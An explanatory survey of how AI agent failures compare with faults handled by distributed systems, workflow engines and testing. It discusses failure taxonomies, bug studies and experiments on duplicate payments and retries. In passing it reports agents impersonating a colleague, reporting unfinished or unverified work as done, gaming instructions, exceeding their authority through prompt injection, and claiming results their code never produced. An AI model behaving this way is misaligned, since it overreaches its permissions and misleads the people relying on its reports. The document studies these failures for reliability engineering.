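# AI agent failures and established software engineering: what carries over from distributed systems, workflow engines and testing, and what is new

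## Agents, faults and the question of novelty

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained to continue text) placed inside another program that lets it choose and carry out actions over many steps. Developers use agents to write and test code, search the web, book travel and move money, and they build systems in which several agents split a job and send each other messages. These systems lose messages, pay twice, overwrite each other's files and pass tests they should fail. Banks and large websites had many of the same problems long before language models existed, and three branches of software engineering deal with them: distributed systems, workflow engines and testing. Researchers disagree about how many of the existing solutions still work when the unreliable part is a language model.

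### One task, from request to tool calls

*When the Orchestrator Isn't Code*, an essay on agents that spend money, gives the example of a user who asks for a particular pair of running shoes in size 11, shipped home. The request goes first to the *harness*, the ordinary software around the model. The harness combines the request with standing instructions and a description of the available tools, and sends it all to the model as one long text. The model writes back a *tool call*, such as a search of the retailer's catalogue. The call is only text until the harness reads it and runs the search. The harness then adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of another tool call.

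If all goes well, four things have changed by then: the retailer holds a cart, the card company has authorised a payment, the retailer has accepted an order, and a warehouse has one pair fewer in stock.

The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Its apparent memory is state that the harness stores and passes back to it: the record of the conversation, files, and notes from earlier sessions. The retailer and the card company hold the rest of the state, and the harness can access only what the tools report about it. The harness therefore depends heavily on each tool's *contract*, meaning the behavior the tool guarantees to its callers, such as whether a repeated request is harmless and how soon a change becomes visible. The harness may also give part of the job, such as comparing prices, to a second agent with its own instructions. That agent's reply comes back as more text, much like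 a search result.

Now suppose the machine crashes after the card company has authorised the payment but before the retailer has taken the order. The card has a hold on it, no order exists, and the user doesn't know what happened. After a restart, a harness without its own records cannot determine whether a call was never sent or was sent but its reply was lost. If it restarts the task, the agent will search, choose an item and try to check out again, and the user may pay twice unless the retailer or the card company detects the duplicate.

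### Fault, error, failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, is the standard reference for the terms engineers use for the stages of such a mishap. A system's *service* is its behaviour as its users perceive it. A *failure* is the event in which that service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the cause of the error, or what investigators judge to be the cause. In the shopping case, the crash is the fault, the missing record of the payment is the error, and the held money with no shoes is the failure. Many errors never cause a failure, since a wrong value that nothing reads does no harm. The terms also depend on where one draws the system's boundary, because the failure of a part is a fault in the larger system that contains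 it.

Agents can go from fault to error to failure without any machine breaking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies the 2004 vocabulary to the log of an agent in a simulated software company. The agent's task was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for an answer. The fault was the choice to rename an account instead of searching the staff directory. The error was the false entry in the agent's running record that the question had reached Alex Turner. The failure came when the run ended after 22 minutes, with the repository not copied and the account still under the wrong name.

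Distributed-systems engineers also sort faults by how the component misbehaves. After a *crash fault*, it stops. With an *omission fault*, it keeps running but skips something, such as a message it should have sent. With a *timing fault*, it does the right thing too early or too late. With a *Byzantine fault*, it behaves arbitrarily, which can include sending different or false messages to different parties. Protecting against faults later in this list takes much more work, because a stopped component at least doesn't send out false information about its work. Designers therefore put effort into building components that halt when something goes wrong inside them, a property that Avižienis and colleagues list as "fail-stop".

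### What the three branches of engineering are for

Distributed systems engineering makes many networked computers, which share no memory or clock, behave like one dependable service even when some of them crash and some messages arrive late, twice or never. Its tools include timeouts, retries, locks, replicated copies and voting. A designer first writes down a fault model, which states what kinds of fault may occur and how many at once, and then shows that the service keeps working within those limits, with no guarantee outside them.

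Workflow engines run multi-step jobs that may last minutes or months, such as an insurance claim or a travel booking that waits two days for a manager's approval. Products such as Temporal and Restate offer *durable execution*, which means the engine logs the result of each step and, after a crash, resumes from the log instead of repeating completed steps. They aim for an *exactly-once* effect, with no required action skipped or repeated. If a later step fails permanently, the engine runs a *compensation* for the earlier ones, such as refunding a charge.

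Testing finds faults before users do. A tester runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the actual output with the expected output. The *test oracle* decides whether the output is correct, and it may be a stored answer, a rule or a person. Testing relies on repetition, since a test that passed yesterday and fails today points to something that changed in between. Some tests deliberately cause faults in the program's environment. For example, the engineer Christopher Meiklejohn built Filibuster, a tool that injects timeouts and connection errors into calls between services so that developers encounter them before release.

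### Three views of the precedent

Meiklejohn also argues, more clearly than most, that agent failures are distributed-systems failures. His *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem* (2026) begins with two coding agents that each created a database change numbered 267, the second silently replacing the first. He then matches agent failures to textbook ones. An agent that fills its context window is a crashed process, a rate limit that cuts agents off from each other is a network partition, and a plausible but wrong bug fix that others build on is a Byzantine fault. In his view, these failures follow from having several writers, no shared clock and partial failure, so better prompts will not remove them. Ewen, van Dongen and Shilman agree in *Durable AI Loops* (2025) that agents can fail in every way distributed systems do, and add that an agent is "just regular code". They work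 for Restate, which sells software for handling such failures.

*Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem*, an essay by a verification researcher, takes this furthest. It argues against the advice to wait for smarter models. Several agents who build one program from one loosely worded prompt must settle on a single reading of it. This is a consensus problem, and consensus has proven limits that don't depend on how intelligent the participants are. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson showed in 1985 that if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one participant may crash, no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement. Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed in 1982 that tolerating *f* Byzantine participants takes at least 3*f* + 1 participants, so four agents could tolerate one that misread the prompt. (The essay's own inequality is one too high.)

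That is true, but the theorems are less restrictive than they sound. The 1985 result rules out a guarantee of agreement, but systems routinely reach agreement by adding timeouts or a detector for crashed participants, as the essay's author acknowledges. The result also concerns deterministic protocols, which a group of models with randomly sampled outputs may not be. The 1982 bound is usually paired with a majority vote, and the author concedes that voting helps little when every agent can write a different valid program.

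Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) give some experimental support for comparing agent teams to distributed systems in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*. They name four properties that agent teams share with networked computers: each member sees only its own context, members work at the same time, they communicate by messages, and they make mistakes. They then tested whether teams obey Amdahl's law, under which *s* workers can speed up a job by at most 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*), where *p* is the fraction of the job that can run in parallel. Five workers can go about 3.6 times as fast as one when *p* is 0.9, and about 1.2 times as fast when it is 0.2. Teams of one to five agents received sets of twenty programming subtasks with more or fewer dependencies among them, and the sets with fewer dependencies gave larger speedups, as the law predicts. On the most parallel sets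 the teams stayed well below the cap, mainly because of two of the three models. The result is sound, but it is little evidence on whether remedies built for computers suit language models, because Amdahl's law limits any division of labour. Mieczkowski and colleagues also note that agents' messages are ambiguous and that their failures can be semantic and probabilistic.

People who regard a component that writes its own next step as a new kind of program start from those reservations. An ordinary network delivers a message, corrupts it or loses it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that messages between agents can also drift in meaning over several exchanges with no obvious error in any one of them, and that the classical theory of coordination has no counterpart for this. Wang and colleagues give a more practical example. The usual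 protection against paying twice is an *idempotency key*, an identifier sent with a request so that the service carries it out at most once. A conventional program retries by sending the same request, but a model writes the request again, perhaps with different content, so a key computed from the first version may not match one computed from the second. They make a similar point about stored state, where a checksum proves that a note is intact but not that it is true.

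Randomness alone is a weak argument for novelty, since workflow engines exist partly to record the results of unpredictable operations and replay them. Regenerated requests and open-ended plans are stronger arguments. Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026) present *LogAct*, a design that logs an agent's actions before they run. They object that durable workflow engines expect the developer to lay out the possible paths and compensations in advance, while an agent's path emerges one step at a time. This directly contradicts the "regular code" view of Ewen and colleagues. *When the Orchestrator Isn't Code* takes a position between the two. It lists seven duties that surround a single bank transfer by an agent, including checking the journal for an earlier attempt, recording the intention before acting and registering a way to reverse the transfer. Six are established bookkeeping, and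 only the seventh, keeping the model's reasons along with the action, counts as new.

Other researchers look for precedents outside computing. Companies, courts and hospitals get dependable work from people who misread instructions, misreport results and improvise. Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, attributes this to structures that separate duties, restrict information and subject work to hostile review. He built a writing system in which one agent drafts, a second checks the draft against the sources, and a third judges the argument without access to the sources. The checking agent classed 52% of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated. Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026), in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, describe agents as fallible "just like all the humans we have ever hired" and give critics a veto over the work of planners and executors.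 They report that the critics caught over 90% of errors before users saw them, across 522 sessions at their own company. Neither figure comes from a controlled experiment. Waites acknowledges this about his own figure and discloses that his system drafted the paper.

The engineering literature offers some support for the organisational view. Avižienis and colleagues count humans and organisations among systems, and they class harmful decisions by people who lack the skill for the job as *incompetence faults*. Organisations can commit these faults too, and their example is a project to replace the American air traffic control system, which wasted $1.5 billion.

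But organisations also rely on qualities in their members that agents may lack. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) favours borrowing from organisation science, but notes that agents lack human experience, keep to an assigned role inconsistently over a long exchange, and are easier to manipulate in groups than a single model is. However, it can be easier to restrict what an agent reads than what a person reads. Waites points out that an agent cannot read a document if its harness gives it no access, whereas an anonymous reviewer can break the rules and look up the author.

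### Eight failing agents

In April 2026 LogAct's first author, Mahesh Balakrishnan, published a list of eight failing agents: crashed, zombie, dining philosophers, slow, lazy, clever, rogue and stupid. The names alone are enough to sort them provisionally.

The crashed agent is a crash fault. The zombie agent resumes work on old orders after the others have presumed it dead, a known hazard in systems that replace machines that stop responding. The dining philosophers are the textbook deadlock, in which each diner holds one fork and waits for a neighbour's. The slow agent is a timing fault. The lazy agent resembles an omission fault, but it may report the skipped work as done. The clever agent satisfies the wording of its instructions in a way their author never intended, like a salesman who games a bonus scheme. The rogue agent exceeds its authority, sometimes because of *prompt injection*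 (text in its input that the model follows as if the user had written it), and most resembles a corrupt or deceived insider. The stupid agent had the information it needed but chose badly, which is close to an incompetence fault.

The list runs from faults covered in systems textbooks to faults usually attributed to employees. Existing tools seem suited to crashed, zombie, deadlocked and slow agents. Lazy and rogue agents probably need modified versions of those tools. For clever and stupid agents, the obvious candidates are the supervision and review that organisations use on people.

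This sorting groups failures by resemblance, but a remedy for one failure may not work for another that resembles it. A process monitor will report a slow agent as alive even if the agent is stuck in a tool call that never ends. A crashed program can repeat its steps when restarted, but a restarted agent may choose different ones.

### How to judge a remedy

A better test is to take a specific remedy, state what it requires of the component it protects, and check whether agents meet that requirement, using measurements where they exist. LogAct, by Balakrishnan and colleagues, does this for four recovery methods, stating what each assumes and why agents break that assumption. A remedy *carries over* if agents already meet its requirement. It *carries over with changes* if engineers can make them meet it, usually by moving some duty from the model to the harness. It *does not carry over* if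 nobody can do this at present.

An established technique may carry over to one part of an agent system but not to another. Replication, for example, keeps a service running by sending the same commands in the same order to several copies, which must all end up in the same state. A harness that only appends entries to a log meets this requirement, but a model whose output is randomly sampled does not, nor does an agent whose most important state is an order in a retailer's database.

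## What collections of agent failures show

Counts of agent failures come mainly from bug reports filed by developers and from *traces*, the step-by-step logs of agents attempting benchmark tasks. Bug reports often describe outside services that stopped responding and software packages that are no longer compatible. In traces, agents instead repeat finished work, stop at the wrong time and act against their own stated plans. Established remedies seem to work much better on the problems in bug reports than on those in traces.

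### What developers report

For *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) labelled 1,196 failures from GitHub. They began with about 7,000 search hits, the newest from August 2025, and filtered them down to 995 reports and proposed code changes, of which 467 contained at least one genuine agent failure. A language model split each report into single faults, and people checked the splits before labelling began.

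Li and colleagues attribute 51.7% of the failures to the agent, 47.5% to outside conditions such as infrastructure and APIs (the interfaces through which programs call each other), and 0.8% to both. They give the example of a failed tool call. The agent is responsible if the model invented an argument, and outside conditions are responsible if the request was valid but the service was down. Both contributed if the service returned a malformed reply and the agent used it without checking. Two people who labelled the same 150 failures agreed fairly well on this attribution, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

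The 0.8% figure is probably too low. Li and colleagues first split every report into single-fault pieces, so a failure that needs two causes, such as a double payment after a lost reply, can enter the data as two separate failures.

The most common type was a failing outside service or tool, at 26.3%, followed by an agent misusing a tool, at 14.9%. Most of the failures (77.3%) arose while the agent was carrying out its steps, and few arose in planning or in writing the final answer. Li and colleagues also coded 397 failure records from research papers, and only 30.7% of those arose during execution. Planning failures make up 8.1% of the records from papers and 0.7% of those from GitHub. Li and colleagues warn against reading these gaps as differences in how often things go wrong, since each source may make different failures visible.

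Their attribution seems to show where a repair belongs, though the evidence is thin. They inspected 50 failures from the largest cluster, in which the agent was acting on its environment, and found a visible fix for 17. Ten of those 17 had been attributed to causes outside the agent, and developers had fixed all ten outside it. The other seven had been attributed to the agent, and developers had fixed four of them inside it.

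Because agents change quickly, Li and colleagues also checked whether their scheme was out of date. They repeated their literature search for July 2025 to September 2026 and used the unchanged scheme to classify 69 new failure records from 12 papers. All but one fitted an existing type, and the exception was a case of "context collapse". The test is weaker than this result suggests, because the scheme has 65 types, including catch-alls for failures whose details are unclear, and the new records came only from papers, not from newer GitHub reports.

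Two other studies from 2026 look more closely at the software around the model. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examines 385 faults sampled from 13,602 resolved reports and code changes in 40 popular Python projects. The most common root cause (28.0%) was a mismatch in data format, where one component produces data the next cannot read. The second (21.9%) was *dependency drift*, where an outside library changes or drops support for something the project relies on. For example, one agent framework could not be installed on Windows because it needed a library that does not run there.

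The counts reported by Shah and colleagues give weak support to their conclusion that agent failures "differ fundamentally from those in traditional software systems". They place 155 faults in infrastructure and reliability and 86 in reasoning and control, and broken installations are a familiar fault in traditional software. The format mismatches are more plausibly new, because the component producing the data is often a model whose output varies. Ordinary software faults can also cause strange agent behaviour. Of 24 reports of agents repeating steps, breaking their roles or otherwise misbehaving, 12 were traced to the way the surrounding software managed stored state.

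The other study concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting models to outside tools. An *MCP server* is a program that offers such tools to an agent. In *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026) gathered 3,282 bug reports from 279 MCP server projects. Only 407 concerned the protocol, and most of the rest were about things like user interfaces, databases and deployment.

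Taraghi and colleagues found 31.7% of the protocol faults in the link between server and tool, 28.6% in the link between server and host application, and 27.5% in the server's own setup. Two thirds of the practitioners they surveyed had encountered faults in handling a tool's response. A task can therefore fail on the reply even when the harness finds the right tool and calls it successfully. Engineers have long dealt with tool contract problems like this by checking every reply against an agreed format and size limit.

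### What traces record

The standard collection of traces is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri, Pan and colleagues built it from 1,642 traces of seven multi-agent frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 modes (*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, 2025).

Six experts first read 150 traces, which averaged over 15,000 lines each, without a prepared list of failures. They named problems as they found them and continued until no new kinds appeared. Three annotators then labelled small batches independently, argued over their differences and rewrote the definitions, repeating this until their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88. OpenAI's model o1 then labelled the full collection. When given worked examples, o1 found 77% of the failures that people had marked in a test set, and 83% of the failures it marked were correct. Its kappa against the human labels was 0.77, up from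 0.58 without the examples.

The percentages that follow describe traces from models that agent developers have since replaced. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini produced 919 of the traces (56%). The rest came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two open models, one of them the small CodeLlama-7b.

The percentages add up to 100, so they must be shares of all the labels rather than of traces, and one trace can carry several labels. Step repetition makes up 15.7% of the labels but may have occurred in a much larger share of traces.

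The choice of frameworks also strongly affects how a collection ranks failures. ChatDev and MetaGPT both simulate a software company staffed by agents. Cemri and colleagues ran both on the same 100 programming tasks with the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder. Agents failed to recognise when to stop in 94 of the ChatDev runs and 3 of the MetaGPT runs, so a collection with more ChatDev runs would have ranked this failure higher. A failure that looks like poor judgement by the model can therefore depend almost entirely on the framework.

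### The fourteen modes and their counterparts

The table pairs each MAST mode with the closest established remedy. The shares come from Cemri and colleagues. The pairings and verdicts are editorial judgements, and another engineer would make some of them differently.

| Failure mode | Share of labels | Nearest established counterpart | Provisional verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% | Acceptance tests written from the requirements | Carries over with changes |
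| Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% | Permissions attached to a role | Carries over |
| Step repetition | 15.7% | Loop guard | Carries over |
| Loss of conversation history | 2.8% | Durable log outside the process | Carries over with changes |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 12.4% | Explicit exit condition | Carries over with changes |
| Conversation reset | 2.2% | Resuming from a checkpoint | Carries over |
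| Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% | Rejection of incomplete input | Carries over with changes |
| Task derailment | 7.4% | Watchdog timer | Does not carry over |
| Information withholding | 0.85% | Required fields in messages | Carries over with changes |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | Acknowledgement of delivery | Does not carry over |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | 13.2% | None obvious | Does not carry over |
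| Premature termination | 6.2% | Check of results before exit | Carries over with changes |
| No or incomplete verification | 8.2% | Compulsory tests before release | Carries over with changes |
| Incorrect verification | 9.1% | Independent test oracle | Carries over with changes |

On this sorting, about 19% of the labels fall under remedies that carry over, 58% under remedies that carry over with changes, and 23% under remedies that do not. These totals depend heavily on a few rows. Step repetition makes up most of the first group, which would shrink to under 4% without it. If nobody can write acceptance tests or input checks for loosely worded requests, two more rows would move to the last group and raise it to 41%.

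A loop guard is a counter that stops a program after too many repetitions. It needs something outside the agent that can count the steps and end the run, and the harness can do both because it makes every call. Setting the limit is harder. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied MAST to 310 traces of an agent diagnosing outages in computer systems, run with three newer models. Step repetition appeared in over 90% of the successful runs by one of them, Kimi-K2. Human engineers also query the same measurement several times to see whether a repair is holding. A guard that stopped the agent at the first repeated query would have ended most of those successful runs.

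Most of the rows marked "with changes" involve taking a decision away from the model. An agent normally decides whether it has finished, whether it has tested enough, and whether the test passed. An exit condition or a compulsory test moves that decision to the harness. Sebin and colleagues also recommend this, by requiring outside evidence, such as a cleared alert, before the agent may stop. They found that Gemini-3-Flash often identified the right signals and then declared success without confirming it. Incorrect verification was 52% more common in its failed runs than in its successful ones, though their article lists this failure mode as fatal in one place and recoverable in another. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which applies MAST to over 1,600 failed runs, reports that verification problems remain common on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs.

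Some direct evidence suggests that such changes help. Cemri and colleagues altered ChatDev so that work ended only when a senior agent confirmed that every review was satisfied, with a cap on the number of rounds. With the same model, the number of programming tasks completed successfully rose from 8 of 32 (25.0%) to 13 (40.6%). This is weak evidence because the sample is small, and the gain on an easier benchmark was under two percentage points.

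In the rows marked "does not carry over", the usual remedy doesn't detect the failure. A watchdog timer restarts a program that has stopped responding, but an agent that has drifted off its task still responds. Kimi-K2 drifted in about a quarter of its failed runs, often by abandoning the outage after a minor tool error to debug its own investigation scripts. Similarly, an acknowledgement confirms that a message reached another agent, but not that the agent took it into account.

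Reasoning-action mismatch, in which an agent writes that it will do one thing and then does another, is the clearest candidate for a new kind of failure. A conventional program can do something its programmer didn't intend, but it doesn't write a plan in prose at run time and then contradict it, so engineers never needed a remedy for that. Better models seem to do it less often, but they still do it. Sebin and colleagues found the mismatch in 94% of traces from GPT-OSS-120B and 92% of Kimi-K2's failed runs, compared with 31% for Gemini-3-Flash.

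The harness may matter here too. With CodeLlama, Cemri and colleagues found the mismatch in 93 of 100 ChatDev runs but only 18 of 100 MetaGPT runs. Perhaps MetaGPT's more rigid procedures keep the model on its plan, or ChatDev's long conversations contain more statements to contradict. If the first explanation is right, the verdict in the table could change.

The table also has no row for an outage or a broken API, because MAST concentrates on how agents behave and coordinate. When Li and colleagues mapped their own failure types onto MAST, 63% of their GitHub failures had no counterpart. Duplicate payments are missing as well, probably because of the choice of tasks. Half of the MAST traces come from programming tasks and many of the others from mathematics. Agents operated everyday services such as shopping and e-mail in only 30 of the 1,642 traces, and those services were simulated. Timeouts,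 retries and idempotency keys exist for failures such as outages and duplicate payments, so the 19% probably understates how much of established engineering applies to agents that act on the outside world.

### Reporting bias

A bug tracker records problems that developers can see and expect to fix, such as a crash that leaves an error message to paste into a report. A user may never notice that an agent booked a worse hotel than it could have found, because that failure produces no error message.

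Shah and colleagues and Taraghi and colleagues both narrowed the record further by using only closed reports. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) keeps only reports with a confirmed fix to the framework's core code. An earlier study of eight frameworks, summarised in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), drew on 4,700 resolved issues. These filters favour faults in ordinary code, because a developer can close a report about a wrong file path far more easily than one about a model's poor judgement.

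Shah and colleagues discarded reports that nobody could reproduce, as did Taraghi and colleagues. This is good practice for conventional software, where such reports are often mistakes. But a model with randomly sampled output may fail once and then succeed on the same input ten times in a row, so the filter probably removes some of the failures most specific to agents. Most of the 145 developers whom Shah and colleagues surveyed said the list covered the faults they had met, but some pointed to gaps of this kind and suggested adding failures of meaning and of coordination between agents.

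*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) takes a more promising approach by selecting reports of bugs that appear only after a particular response from the model. The reports cover two coding agents, Codex and Gemini-CLI, and two agent frameworks, LangChain and CrewAI. This approach still depends on somebody having noticed the bug and reported it.

Benchmark traces avoid that dependence, because researchers keep every run. Someone must still mark a run as wrong, and a grader who reads only the final output will miss some failures. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which covers 800 runs on research tasks, notes that an agent may claim a result its own code does not produce, or describe a method that its logs show it never ran. The finished report gives no sign of either. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, likewise found that faulty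 runs often complete without any error signal. Failure labels can also overstate harm. Cemri and colleagues found half of their 14 failure modes in successful runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT too.

Even careful annotators disagree about what went wrong in a failed run. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators identified the agent and the step responsible for each failure. Their first-round agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale interpreted much like kappa. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), annotators with software-engineering backgrounds chose the most important of only four categories, adapted from MAST, and their agreement was 0.62. Cemri and colleagues reached 0.88 after three rounds of discussion on small batches, so their result is a better guide to what trained annotators can achieve with settled definitions than to what a developer would achieve with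 the same list.

Models do worse when they label without much guidance. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested models on whole transcripts of debates between agents. The models could sometimes identify broad categories of error, but they had trouble assigning an error to a particular turn or determining whether a later reply had repaired it. In *MAESTRO*, several judge models gave different causes of failure for the same outputs. These results are a reason for some caution about MAST because o1 supplied most of its labels, although the worked examples clearly improved o1's accuracy.

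None of these sources measures how often agents fail in deployment. That would require a count of all the tasks agents attempted, including the successful ones, which bug trackers don't have. Benchmarks do have that count, but researchers chose the tasks, often for their difficulty. Cemri and colleagues report failure rates between 41% and 86.7% across their systems, but these rates are for particular benchmarks and old models, and are not estimates of how often deployed agents fail. Some taxonomies include no counts. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, assembles 15 modes from earlier literature, which is useful as a checklist but doesn't show which modes deserve attention first.

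## Timeouts, retries and duplicate actions

The collections of agent failures contain hardly any duplicate payments, but in 2026 several researchers deliberately caused duplicate actions by interrupting agents' requests to simulated services. They then counted how often each action took effect. The best models seldom repeat an action if they can check whether the first attempt worked, but they often do if the first attempt is still on its way. In that case, the most reliable protection is an idempotency key, which the service has to support.

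### What a timeout leaves open

A program that sends a request over a network reports a timeout if no reply arrives within a limited time. The network may have lost the request, in which case nothing happened, or it may have lost the reply after the service did the work. The request may also still be in a queue and take effect later. The program gets the same error in all three cases. The payments company Square warns in its documentation that a second attempt can cause a double charge.

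Suppose a harness asks a card company to charge $120 for running shoes and the request times out. The number of charges the customer ends up with depends on what happened to the request and on what the harness does next:

| Next step | Request lost | Reply lost | Request delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Send it again, no key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Look for the charge, send again if there is none | 1 | 1 | 2 |
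| Send it again with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the last row, the harness must have attached a key, say "order-5512-payment", to the first request. The card company stores the key with the result. If only the reply got lost, the second request matches the stored key, and the card company returns the first result without charging again. If the first request is delayed, the second makes the charge, and the first has no effect when it arrives because it has the same key.

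The *status query* in the third row fails in the last column because the harness looks before the delayed charge exists. Another remedy is the *conditional write*, a request that takes effect only if the record is still in an expected state (for example, "mark order 5512 as paid if it is unpaid"). A repeat then fails harmlessly. This suits changes to an existing record better than e-mails or charges, which create something new each time. Brooker (2014) knew of no way to get exactly-once effects for every kind of action and suspected that none exists. His practical answer was to design actions so that repeating them changes nothing.

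Stripe returns an error if a repeated idempotency key arrives with different parameters, and it may delete keys after 24 hours, after which it treats a repeat as a new request. The billing service Chargebee recognises a key for only 30 minutes. The caller must also send the same key with each retry, and AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns*, a guide for agent developers, says this is where most teams go wrong. If the caller generates a new key from the current time or a random number at each retry, the key doesn't prevent duplicate actions. AWS recommends computing the key from the workflow's identifier, the type of task and the body of the request.

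That recipe is risky if a model writes the body, since a reworded retry gets a new key, as Wang and colleagues warned. It is safer for the harness to choose a key for the intended action before the first attempt, save it, and resend the saved request unchanged. (Restarting an agent from a saved state makes this harder, since the model may then write the whole request anew.)

Some services don't accept idempotency keys. For these, lecture slides from UT Austin suggest putting a searchable marker, such as a job number, into whatever the request creates, and searching for it before retrying. The marker makes a status query more precise, but it doesn't help if the original request is still on its way.

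### A sandbox with a ledger

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Jiapeng Li, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. Its sandbox, LIMBO, simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, e-mail, a database and software deployment. Twelve task templates cover ordinary office work, such as charging three customers for an invoice and then notifying the finance team. LIMBO disrupts one chosen request in each faulty run and records every effect that actually took place. A duplicate counts even if the agent later reverses it, because a customer refunded for a double charge has still temporarily paid twice.

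There are twelve kinds of fault. Four are timeouts: the request never runs, it runs but the reply is lost, it runs 90 seconds after it was sent, or it runs between 40 seconds and two hours after it was sent. Li calls the last two *late commits*. In two others, the service returns a general server error (HTTP 500), in one case after the action has succeeded. Another fault stops a batch of database rows halfway through. In *redelivery*, the network delivers one request twice, but the agent sees an ordinary success. The remaining four, such as a rate limit or a renamed field, are unambiguous.

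The tools differ in what they guarantee, as real tools do. Eleven kinds of write cause harm if repeated, and only two of those accept an idempotency key. Some searches return results that are two or three minutes out of date, and one social platform has no way to list posts. An agent can let simulated time pass or ask a simulated operator, who checks the true state and answers after 15 simulated minutes.

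Nine models from five companies ran in a minimal harness, and some also ran in three production harnesses: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI. In total, Li graded 25,930 attempts, which he calls episodes.

### When the agent can check, and when it can't

When the reply to a write was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the write in 0.5% of episodes. They nearly always checked whether the write had taken effect before doing anything else. Two weaker models, GPT-5.4 mini and Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, duplicated it in 18%. When the server returned an error even though the write had succeeded, the strong models duplicated it in 8% of episodes and the weaker ones in 47%.

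When a write took effect only after the request had timed out (a late commit), the strong models duplicated it in 56% of episodes. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to announce a software release on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, didn't find the announcement, posted it again and later reported the task complete. The original post appeared 90 seconds after it was sent.

Waiting longer didn't help, at least the way the agents did it. All 123 episodes in which the agent waited at least a minute before resending ended in a duplicate. Almost all of these involved services whose searches lag. For example, the Sent folder lags by up to two minutes, so an e-mail that goes out at 90 seconds may not show up there until 210 seconds. The agents waited out the documented lag, but counted it from the error instead of from the unknown moment when the late request would take effect.

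The rate was 74% under redelivery. Nothing appears to be wrong, so the agent has no reason to check. Only an idempotency key on the first request prevents the duplicate.

These rates apply to requests that LIMBO had already disrupted. How often agents pay twice in ordinary use also depends on how often real requests are delayed or delivered twice, which these studies did not measure.

Li then fitted a statistical model to estimate how much of the variation in duplicate actions comes from the choice of AI model and how much from the tool contract. For faults that a check can resolve, the choice of AI model accounted for 53% and the contract for 30%. For late commits and redelivery, the contract accounted for 81% and the choice of AI model for 8%. These percentages are shares of the variation that the statistical model explained, which was not all of it.

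The 81% is partly a result of the design, because no agent can prevent redelivery on a service without keys. Li also made this split after the fact. His planned analysis, which pooled the data, attributed 36% to the contract, 9% to the model, and most of the rest to the kind of fault. The split is still more informative, because pooling mixes problems that careful checking can solve with problems it can't.

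A less expected result is that strong models duplicated writes less often on the platform that has no way to list posts. They did so there in 13% of the episodes with a fault that allowed a duplicate, compared with 28% on services with an up-to-date listing. Because they could not check for the post themselves, they asked the operator in 87% of cases. On the other services, they trusted the listing even though it could not include a request still in transit. The comparison favors services without a listing, because the simulated operator always tells the truth, and a real on-call engineer might not know the answer.

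### Two short proofs

The trouble with late commits does not come from poor checking. Li proves that checking alone can't solve it.

Suppose a write that has no idempotency key and does harm if repeated times out at time *t*₀. In world A, the request is lost and will never run. In world B, it runs *δ* seconds after the timeout. Reads lag behind the true state by up to *λ* seconds. If a policy acts only on what the agent can observe and always completes the task in world A within *T* seconds of the timeout, it must resend the request there by *t*₀ + *T*. When *δ* is greater than *T* + *λ*, the agent's observations up to the resend are the same in both worlds, so the policy also resends the request in world B. The original request then runs too, and the action happens twice.

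A policy that never resends avoids duplicates but leaves the task undone in world A. If the service guarantees that no request runs more than *Δ* seconds late, the agent can avoid both problems by waiting until *t*₀ + *Δ* + *λ*, checking, and resending only if the effect is missing. Li notes that few services publish such a bound.

The second proof shows why keys work. Assume that the service carries out at most one request per key and answers any repeat with the original result, and that an interrupted batch resumes where it stopped. The agent keeps sending the request with the same key until the service acknowledges it. The delayed original, redelivered duplicates and retries all carry that key, so at most one takes effect. At least one takes effect because the agent doesn't stop sending before the acknowledgement arrives.

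This second result holds only if the service keeps the key for longer than the original request is delayed. If a service deletes keys after 30 minutes, a retry could succeed in the first minute, and the original request could arrive an hour later and run as a new one. LIMBO's keys never expire, so its results don't cover this case.

### Keys on every write

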